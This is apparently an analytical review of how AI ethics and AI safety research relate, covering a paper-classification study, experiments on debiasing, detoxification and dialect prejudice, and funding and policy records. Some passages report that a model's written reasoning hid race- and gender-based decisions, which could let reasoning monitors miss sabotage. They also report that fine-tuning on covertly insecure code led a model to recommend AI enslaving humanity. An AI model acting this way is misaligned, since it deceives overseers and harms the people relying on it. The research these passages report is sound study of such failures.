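For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added about 1,400 papers to those 383, mostly from 35 organisations that do safety research, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute. For AI ethics, they used the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. The October 2026 revision covers 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields.

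GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. High and low scores on the two scales combine into four modes of engagement:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
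|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 (about 1.4%) | 48 (about 2.7%) |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% |

Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 coexisted, 59 bridged and 32 confronted.

The names of the modes imply more than the scores can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields. But a paper gets low scores if it doesn't mention the other field, and a researcher who speeds up the training of a robot may leave out algorithmic discrimination because it is irrelevant to her work. Under the model's instructions, shared topics also don't count as engagement, so an ethics paper about alignment gets the lowest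 engagement score unless it discusses AI safety as a field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe radical confrontation as trying to discredit the other side, but the scores do not measure tone, so a courteous and careful critique of longtermism could be put in the same category as a polemic. They describe coexistence as an appearance of unity with little real integration, yet a paper needs a high integration score to qualify. Many of the 72 coexistence papers may be good examples of joint work whose authors saw no need to discuss the dispute.

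To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared its scores on 272 papers with human judgements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they saw the model's reasons and reconsidered. Those reasons may have alerted them to passages they had missed, or may simply have persuaded them. Only the lower figures come from judgements that the model could not have influenced.

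Errors of this size hardly affect the main finding but could greatly change the counts of the rare modes. If the model missed engagement in 2% of the papers it classified as disengaged, correcting this would add 68 papers to the other three modes, an increase of over 40%, and still leave more than 93% of papers disengaged.

The choice of papers doesn't explain the silence either. The 383 papers from the earlier review may include many by engineers with no connection to the dispute, but even if all 383 were disengaged, leaving them out would raise the share of safety papers in the other three modes only from about 5% to about 7%.

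### Who confronts whom

Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. If it were equally common in both, chance would produce a split as uneven as 26 to 6 less than once in a thousand times. The difference in bridging, 38 safety papers to 21 ethics papers, is less certain, since chance would produce one that large about once in 27 times. The contrast in confrontation is sharpest among papers outside the disengaged group, where more than a third of ethics papers (26 of 71) are confrontational, compared with about one in fifteen safety papers (6 of 92).

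Differences between the two collections make it hard to conclude that people in AI ethics are more hostile. FAccT and AIES publish essays by philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, for whom criticizing a rival school is normal academic work. The safety papers are mostly technical research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts, where safety researchers are most likely to argue, so a dismissive remark about AI ethics on LessWrong would not have appeared in the data.

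The two sides' arguments also lead to different kinds of paper. Arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms requires discussing AI safety, but someone who believes that extinction matters far more than biased software can work on it without mentioning AI ethics. Critics in AI ethics might reasonably see that neglect as the more damaging form of disrespect, and it would appear in these figures as disengagement.

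### Where the subjects overlap

Many disengaged papers, meaning those that never mention the other field, still share subjects with it. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts of all the papers and assigned each up to three risks from lists for both fields. Of the risks assigned to disengaged safety papers, 28% came from the ethics list, and of those assigned to disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety list. In confrontational papers, which attack the other field, the shares were 57% and 30%, close to those in papers that bridge or coexist.

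Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most contact between the two fields on what AI systems should aim for (values), how to tell whether they work (evaluation), and who should control them (governance). In both fields, about three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group, which totaled 163, addressed what would count as good evidence that a system is safe. An ethics paper and a safety paper both objected that a test can measure something other than what it is named for. The ethics paper criticized many benchmarks for never clearly defining what they are supposed to measure. The safety paper found that a probe, a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not".

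People in AI ethics and AI safety sometimes study the same subject for different purposes. For example, both groups want to know why a model produced a particular output. In AI ethics, this often means giving a rejected applicant an explanation she can act on. In AI safety, it usually means tracing the computation inside the model so that engineers can monitor or control it. A diagram of the model's internal circuits might give the engineers what they need without helping the applicant.

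The harms raised most in public arguments are also studied less often than one might expect. Critics of AI safety often mention worker exploitation and environmental damage, but the annotator assigned the abuse of data workers only 16 times and all four environmental risks together 35 times, compared with 843 for biased automated decisions. On the safety side, the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons came up 21 times, compared with 127 for brittle internal representations, which make a model fail when its input changes slightly. Nobody independently checked these annotations, and an abstract may leave out a risk that the paper discusses. Even so, the open letters of 2023 are a poor guide to what most people in the two fields work on.

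Almost no papers connect the two fields on robustness, or how well a system copes with bad data, unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. Papers that engage with the other field or integrate its concerns tend to deal with values and governance rather than engineering. Between 42% and 50% of papers in the three rarer modes discussed discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% worked on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. None of these differences is individually statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons, though most are in the same direction.

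Their scoring rules probably exaggerate the gap. They instructed the model that showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination was not enough to count as integration, nor was combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique. Yet face-recognition software that fails on darker-skinned women because few of them were in its training data is both unfair and not robust. Fixing it would help both communities, but the resulting paper could still count as disengaged. Whatever the size of the gap, there is a practical case for more joint work, because a safeguard designed for one aim can interfere with another.

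The language of the two fields has also become more alike over the years, mostly because safety's language has changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. The similarity could have grown without researchers reading the other field's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Another possible reason is that both fields now spend much of their time on language models, which became the main subject of AI research in these years.

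### Hostility or indifference

In these two collections, indifference is much more common than hostility. Confrontational papers make up 0.9% of the total, and some of those are probably fair-minded criticism. The co-authorship gap can also be explained without hostility, since people usually write with colleagues who share their training, employer and conferences. Roytburg and Miller say that the obstacles seem more social and institutional than intellectual. They presented their study at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to remove such obstacles, but they noticed that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

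The quarrel may still explain some of the silence. A young researcher who has watched senior people insult one another online might decide never to mention the other field, and her papers would look the same as those of someone who had never heard of it. Interviews, unlike paper counts, could distinguish avoidance from lack of interest.

When people do engage, they reject little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model identify the risks and remedies in the 163 papers and record each paper's attitude to them, which produced 1,254 judgements. The paper endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of these, accepted it with reservations in 26%, and rejected it in only 1.4%. These figures understate the disagreement, because one of the categories was criticism of popular stories about AI, and a paper that attacked warnings of extinction could be recorded as endorsing that criticism. Such criticism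 appeared in 28% of confrontational papers and 24% of bridging ones, so people can dispute how others talk about catastrophe and still work with them.

The same demand can even appear in papers that the study puts in opposite categories. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridge the divide included calls for public bodies with the knowledge and power to oversee AI companies, for instance through audits that the companies do not control. The subject came up in only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers, but in seven of the 26 confrontational ones. These numbers are small, and nobody checked the model's coding against human judgement, but they suggest that some people in AI ethics who write against AI safety want much the same supervision of companies as the safety researchers who are trying to bridge the divide.

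## Tests on AI models: does one safeguard help or hurt the other aim

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety share many concerns, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, but one group's safeguard could still undo the other's when engineers build both into the same model. Experimenters can test this by changing a model for one purpose and measuring what else changes. The experiments so far test methods that safety researchers use or study, such as reading a model's internal workings, filtering abusive text and training on human ratings, but none has measured the risk of catastrophe itself.

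### Editing race out of a hiring decision

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses a tool from AI safety research to correct bias, a problem that AI ethics researchers study. The tool is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder. The paper cites *Gender Shades* among the work that first documented such bias.

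Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts included few other details, the warnings worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same warnings, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Gaps also appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

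The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that mentions of diversity in Meta's description of its culture were causing the bias, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those mentions.

Since warnings had failed, they edited the models' internal representations. At each stage of its calculation, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. The edit works in four steps:

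1. Run the model on simple invented scenarios about people of different races, and average the lists of numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move each list of numbers, *v*, to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

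If the averages for Black and white candidates lie at 3 and 1 on this scale, CVs at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2. The rest of the representation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender.

In tests on four open models, the edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, a clue that removing names from CVs would not hide. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

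The two fields have borrowed methods of this kind from each other. Karvonen and Marks note that early work on erasing concepts from a model aimed to remove protected attributes such as gender. Other researchers later used related methods to control whether a model refuses requests or answers honestly, and Karvonen and Marks applied one of these methods to discrimination.

Karvonen and Marks's experiment also revealed a weakness in a method some safety researchers propose for catching misbehaviour, which is to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The written reasoning never mentioned either. If a model can discriminate without showing it in its written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning could also miss sabotage, although sabotage might require more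 written planning than screening a CV does.

The edit enforces only one idea of fairness, that identical CVs should get identical answers. It doesn't help an applicant whose CV is thinner because earlier employers discriminated against her. It also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply it only to open models, whose release some safety advocates oppose.

### Filters that silenced the people they should protect

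The clearest conflicts come from detoxification, or making a model produce less abusive text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model. They measured the damage from three of them by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With one method, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in standard American English, but rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

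Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on this dialect as on standard English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of another detoxification method, that ratio rose to almost 400. People who compared the models' output also found that detoxified models went off topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

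Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same pattern in a model they trained at DeepMind. They used a commercial program that scores text for toxicity to remove documents from the training data, and the strictest filter discarded 78% of them. The resulting model was worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, with the largest declines on text about women and ethnic minorities and on tweets in African American English.

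Both teams traced the harm to biased labels. Many people who label training examples do not know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a program learns to treat the names of those groups as signs of abuse. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the outputs the scoring program flagged as toxic contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs harmless.

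Detoxification also benefited the same people. When Welbl and colleagues gave the models tweets in African American English to continue, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was small, but the result suggests that speakers of the dialect might have received less abuse from the detoxified models, even though those models understood them less well. Welbl and colleagues thought that less biased classifiers might avoid this trade-off.

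An average can easily hide damage of this kind. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 harmless posts, of which 900 are in the majority dialect and 100 in a minority dialect. It wrongly removes 5% of the first group and 20% of the second:

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly removed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Minority dialect | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

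The overall error rate of 6.5% is close to the majority's, but minority speakers lose posts four times as often. An engineer who tries only to lower the overall rate can widen this gap. Cutting the majority's error rate to 3% would prevent 18 mistakes and bring the overall rate down to 4.7%, but the gap would grow to almost sevenfold. Cutting the minority's error rate to 5% would close the gap but prevent only 15 mistakes and leave the overall rate at 5%, so a team judged on average performance would choose the first improvement.

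Adversarial training can also have uneven effects. Engineers train a model on inputs subtly altered to cause mistakes, to make it harder for attackers to fool. Han Xu and colleagues reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021) that an image classifier trained this way recognised 93% of cars in ordinary pictures but only 65% of cats. On altered pictures, it recognised 67% of cars and 17% of cats. Ordinary training on the same balanced collection did not produce such a disparity. The study compared kinds of object, not groups of people, so it shows how a defence could disadvantage some people but is not evidence that this has happened.

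GPT-2 and the DeepMind model are long obsolete, but filters still shape training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated quality and toxicity filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American English from the text used to train language models. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of that text. The paper also cites Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during later training, were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often gave it lower scores.

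### Prejudice that human feedback left in place

One of the main alignment methods is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that raters prefer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removes unstated racial prejudice. They gave 12 models statements with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives each model was likely to apply to the speaker.

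Most of the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested produced favourable adjectives when asked explicitly about African Americans. But the models favoured words such as "lazy" and "dirty" when given only text in African American English, and these associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard English did not fully explain the negative associations.

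The prejudice also affected hypothetical verdicts. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that models given only a defendant's words convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are evidence of a bias but don't estimate its effect in practice.

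To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the favourability of each model's top adjectives from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The model trained with human feedback had much more positive associations with African Americans by name than the model trained without it, but its associations with their dialect were not significantly different. The safeguard therefore did not make the hidden prejudice worse, although readers of the paper's abstract, which refers to a widening discrepancy, might think it did. The danger is that a developer who checks only for open prejudice will think training has solved the problem. The two models may differ in ways other than human feedback.

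Newer models also have this problem. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 statements in four kinds of English and measured which adjectives the models linked to a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% compared with standard American English and lowered the probability of positive ones by about 11%. All ten models showed the increase in negative adjectives for roommates, and nine showed it for neighbours.

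These effects are small. Changing the dialect shifted the probabilities only modestly more than swapping a person who likes red for one who likes blue. Abdullah and Orji also conclude that the models penalise Nigerian Pidgin, but the evidence is weaker, because Pidgin raised the probability of positive adjectives as well as negative ones. For tenants, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable". A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, although two Nigerian speakers checked them. The study did not cover the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

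The hiring and dialect experiments found biases in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks' models favoured Black candidates whom they could identify by name or college, while dialect alone still counts against its speakers. One explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race when it is easy to recognise, but that this training misses other signals. If so, a warning against racial discrimination may leave one bias in place in a model that also shows the opposite bias.

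Haq and Saldías examined what happens when users state their race. They asked two open models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia passages on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. In others, the user gave no self-description and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English. Google's Gemma-3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to answer when the user claimed to be Black rather than white. Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never refused anyone.

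The unequal treatment of people who say they are Black is real, but Haq and Saldías's own counts fit their explanation for it poorly. They blame safety filters that react to words for race, and they conclude that writing in dialect avoids triggering those filters. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the white profile drew the most of those. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which look more like confusion than caution. Gemma evaded the user presented as a Black executive 630 times. It evaded users without a profile 116 times when they wrote in African American English and 95 times when they wrote in standard English. Most of the drop in evasions therefore seems to come from leaving out the profile, not from using the dialect.

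Training aimed directly at dialect prejudice has had some success. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained models to treat equivalent tweets alike whatever their dialect. This reduced the average gap for some traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but the gains were inconsistent when it compared two tweets directly, as an employer choosing between applicants might. Naming the dialects made the bias worse, and it remained strong even after safety training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations while it runs and is closer to Karvonen and Marks' approach.

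### One fault that produces both kinds of harm

A single mistake in training can lead to harms that worry both communities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the altered model gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice.

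Betley and colleagues measured bigotry only in part. One of their eight questions asked the model what it really thought about women and men, and sexist answers counted as misaligned. Another asked it to choose historical figures for a dinner party, and it sometimes chose leading Nazis. But they scored all these answers on one general scale of alignment. They did not test whether the altered model treated job applicants of different races differently, as Karvonen and Marks did. A model could start making sexist remarks without changing its hiring decisions, or the reverse.

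In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This indicates that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant harming someone who trusted it. Developers who find they have rewarded one kind of misconduct therefore have a reason to check for others, including prejudice, even if the faulty training had nothing to do with race or gender.

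### Harms that a test on a model cannot find

All these experiments recorded a model's answers to questions but did not measure what happens to people afterwards. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words, not which tenants got a flat. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they did not reproduce a full hiring process and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. A program that treats identical CVs identically can still reject thousands of people who have no way to appeal.

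Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that standard tests treat a model as an isolated predictor and so miss how models, people and institutions influence one another. One of her subjects is software that estimates house prices. Its estimates can affect what buyers offer, and those sales can become the data for later estimates. A test that compares the estimates with sale prices might then rate the software as accurate partly because people believed its estimates.

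Improving a model can increase the harm people do with it. If engineers made a face recognition system equally accurate for everyone and resistant to tampering, it would score better on tests of fairness and robustness, but a government could then use it to identify every person at a protest.

Making a safeguard can also hurt people. Someone has to read and label abusive text before a program can learn to filter it out. Welbl and colleagues let their annotators switch to other tasks or opt out, and surveyed them about their well-being. A toxicity score for the finished model would be the same without these protections.

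## Money and political attention since 2023

If money and political attention come from a fixed pool, then funding, legislation and news coverage for present harms should have suffered when extinction became a prominent subject in spring 2023. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test this, because their participants had no budget to divide. Swoboda and colleagues cite a December 2023 analysis in which Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked for evidence in public records. He used five indicators, and later records now exist for several of them.

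### Grunewald's five indicators

Grunewald looked first at policy, pointing to President Biden's executive order and to bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced in 2023 on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The UK's AI Safety Summit fitted his conclusion less well, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. He counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because a summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers.

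His second indicator was Google searches for 14 subjects, people and organisations connected with AI ethics. He compared the months between ChatGPT's release and the spring of 2023 with the period afterwards, and searches for 11 of the 14 rose. He also used a statistical model to estimate how much interest in existential risk had affected each one, allowing for interest in AI generally. Both columns below are in standard deviations, and the second gives the estimated effect of a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk:

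| Search topic | Change after spring 2023 | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) |

Searches for copyright rose more than any others, but the model's estimates suggest they would have risen further without the interest in existential risk. The estimates also suggest that this interest reduced searches for "AI ethics", although Grunewald mentions only copyright as a possible exception to his finding that present harms lost no interest. Only searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, clearly gained. Perhaps journalists who wrote about extinction also quoted critics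 of that concern, which drew more attention to the critics than to the issues they raise. The model is too crude to establish this, because it assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both searches for existential risk and searches for present harms. Grunewald himself calls the result weak evidence.

He found that AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. But follower counts measure a critic's audience, which a public quarrel tends to increase.

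The funding records were more reassuring. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timeline. Grunewald admitted that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not yet appear in the records.

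Grunewald's last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism. People often point out that campaigners against air pollution do not call climate change a distraction. He was unconvinced, because hardly any environmentalists care only about present damage, and some of those few do complain. Air pollution has fallen in rich countries while climate change has taken up more attention, but it might have fallen faster without that shift.

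Grunewald concluded that the five indicators together gave some reason to think present harms had not lost attention or resources so far. In the same post, he wrote that he no longer thought the question important, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have nothing left to argue about. But people who agree that both risks are serious may still need to know whether spending on one reduces spending on the other.

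### Grants on both sides

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has greatly increased its spending on AI safety since Grunewald wrote. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

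Money for public-interest work on AI has grown too. On 14 October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security, which includes automated decisions about credit.

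Less of this money has visibly reached recipients. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* describes the first grants, and in September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million for community-led projects. The member foundations also make their own grants under the programme, so they have spent more than $18 million in total.

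Both sides therefore have more money than in 2023, and there is little sign that one side's gain came out of the other's budget. Coefficient Giving is not among the ten foundations. It says it is spending significantly more this year on global health and farm animals, so its growth in AI safety spending did not require cuts elsewhere. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) presents Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce the influence of wealthy developers, not as a response to safety funders.

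The balance between the two sides has shifted, however. If Humanity AI spent its money evenly, at $100 million a year, that would be about 22% of the two funders' combined total if Coefficient Giving spent as much as it did in 2025, but only 9% if Coefficient Giving spent $1 billion. The share going to public-interest work would fall by more than half, even though its funding stayed the same.

A smaller share could still matter, because AI ethics and AI safety sometimes recruit the same people. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time limits its grantmaking more than anything else, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. A computer scientist who would have studied biased hiring software may take a better-paid job in alignment instead, and this loss to ethics research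 would not appear in any foundation's accounts.

### What counts as ethics money

Any comparison of funding for the two sides depends on which grants are included. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, following a similar sum in 2025. The recipients help people with housing or disability benefits, run arts programmes or publish local news, and may use the money to try out AI or to shape how others use it. Some of this resembles the community work Humanity AI supports, and some helps spread AI.

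Coefficient Giving, a funder closely associated with AI safety, pays for work that is equally hard to classify. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the funder's offer of $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. Many people in AI ethics would consider this subject part of their field.

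A narrow count of public-interest money in 2026 might include only Humanity AI's first $18 million, which is less than a fiftieth of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion. A generous count could include $100 million as Humanity AI's yearly average, the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million, and the full $30 million for health and wellbeing. That total of $180 million is nearly a fifth of the safety figure. Safety funding is larger under both counts, but the ratio changes tenfold depending on which money is labeled public-interest.

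Neither figure covers all the funding in its field. The safety side has other funders, and adding up what organisations receive would count some money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among the donors to FAR.AI, a safety research group. Much work on present harms is funded from larger budgets for civil rights, labour organising or consumer protection.

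Government spending is also hard to compare. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became its AI Safety Institute (since renamed, with a narrower remit). This spending is easy to count because the institute has its own budget, but a regulator that investigates a discriminatory lender may spend a good deal on AI without recording it separately.

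### Federal documents and news coverage

Grunewald's best example from policy did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which removed its provisions on dangerous models as well as those on bias. A broader record comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, who examined 684 federal documents on AI dated between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model recorded which risks each document mentioned, and whether it set out detailed measures against them:

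| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

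A critic of AI safety could point out that dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination does. A safety advocate could reply that discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to the fear of losing control. The low counts for inequality and concentrated power support the complaint that officials neglect some present harms, but security weaknesses, which concern both sides, get far more attention than anything else in the table. Hung and colleagues counted proposals as well as laws. They did not report changes over time, so their counts can't show whether attention shifted away from discrimination after 2023.

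Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected news articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort the harms in them into seven categories. An article could cover several categories. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% failures and limits of AI systems.

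The seven categories do not include existential risk. Stories about extinction were counted under failures and limits, together with stories about a chatbot's flimsy safeguards. Right-wing American outlets wrote more of the extinction stories, and left-wing outlets wrote more of the safeguard stories. The discrimination category is just as mixed. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, but the right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives or showed America's founders as people of colour. The higher percentage therefore doesn't by itself show that right-wing outlets had taken up the cause of AI ethics.

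The release of ChatGPT makes the effect of extinction talk even harder to isolate. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage grew so much after November 2022 that almost every AI topic got more space, and that the tone of coverage became more cautious and even alarmist. Stories about bias would therefore probably have increased even if extinction had displaced some of them. Good news about AI may take up more space than either bias or extinction. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors found that most coverage was favourable and treated AI as an economic subject.

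### Cuts at the companies

Companies have cut both ethics and safety teams. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, Platformer reported, though it kept a separate office that sets rules for responsible AI. A Microsoft executive had told the team that the company's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Both companies made these cuts before the open letters on pausing AI and on extinction, so the letters cannot have caused them.

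OpenAI's safety researchers had a similar experience. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

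Product development is therefore more likely to compete with ethics and safety teams for resources than the two teams are to compete with each other. Funding outside the companies is just as uneven. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, 150 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety the following year. Investors would not otherwise have given that money to auditors or alignment researchers, but a company can assign its engineers and computing power either to building a product or to checking it.

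Companies' publications give the critics better evidence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability in a broad sense, including bias. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined. One would expect this pattern if AI safety had displaced AI ethics inside the companies.

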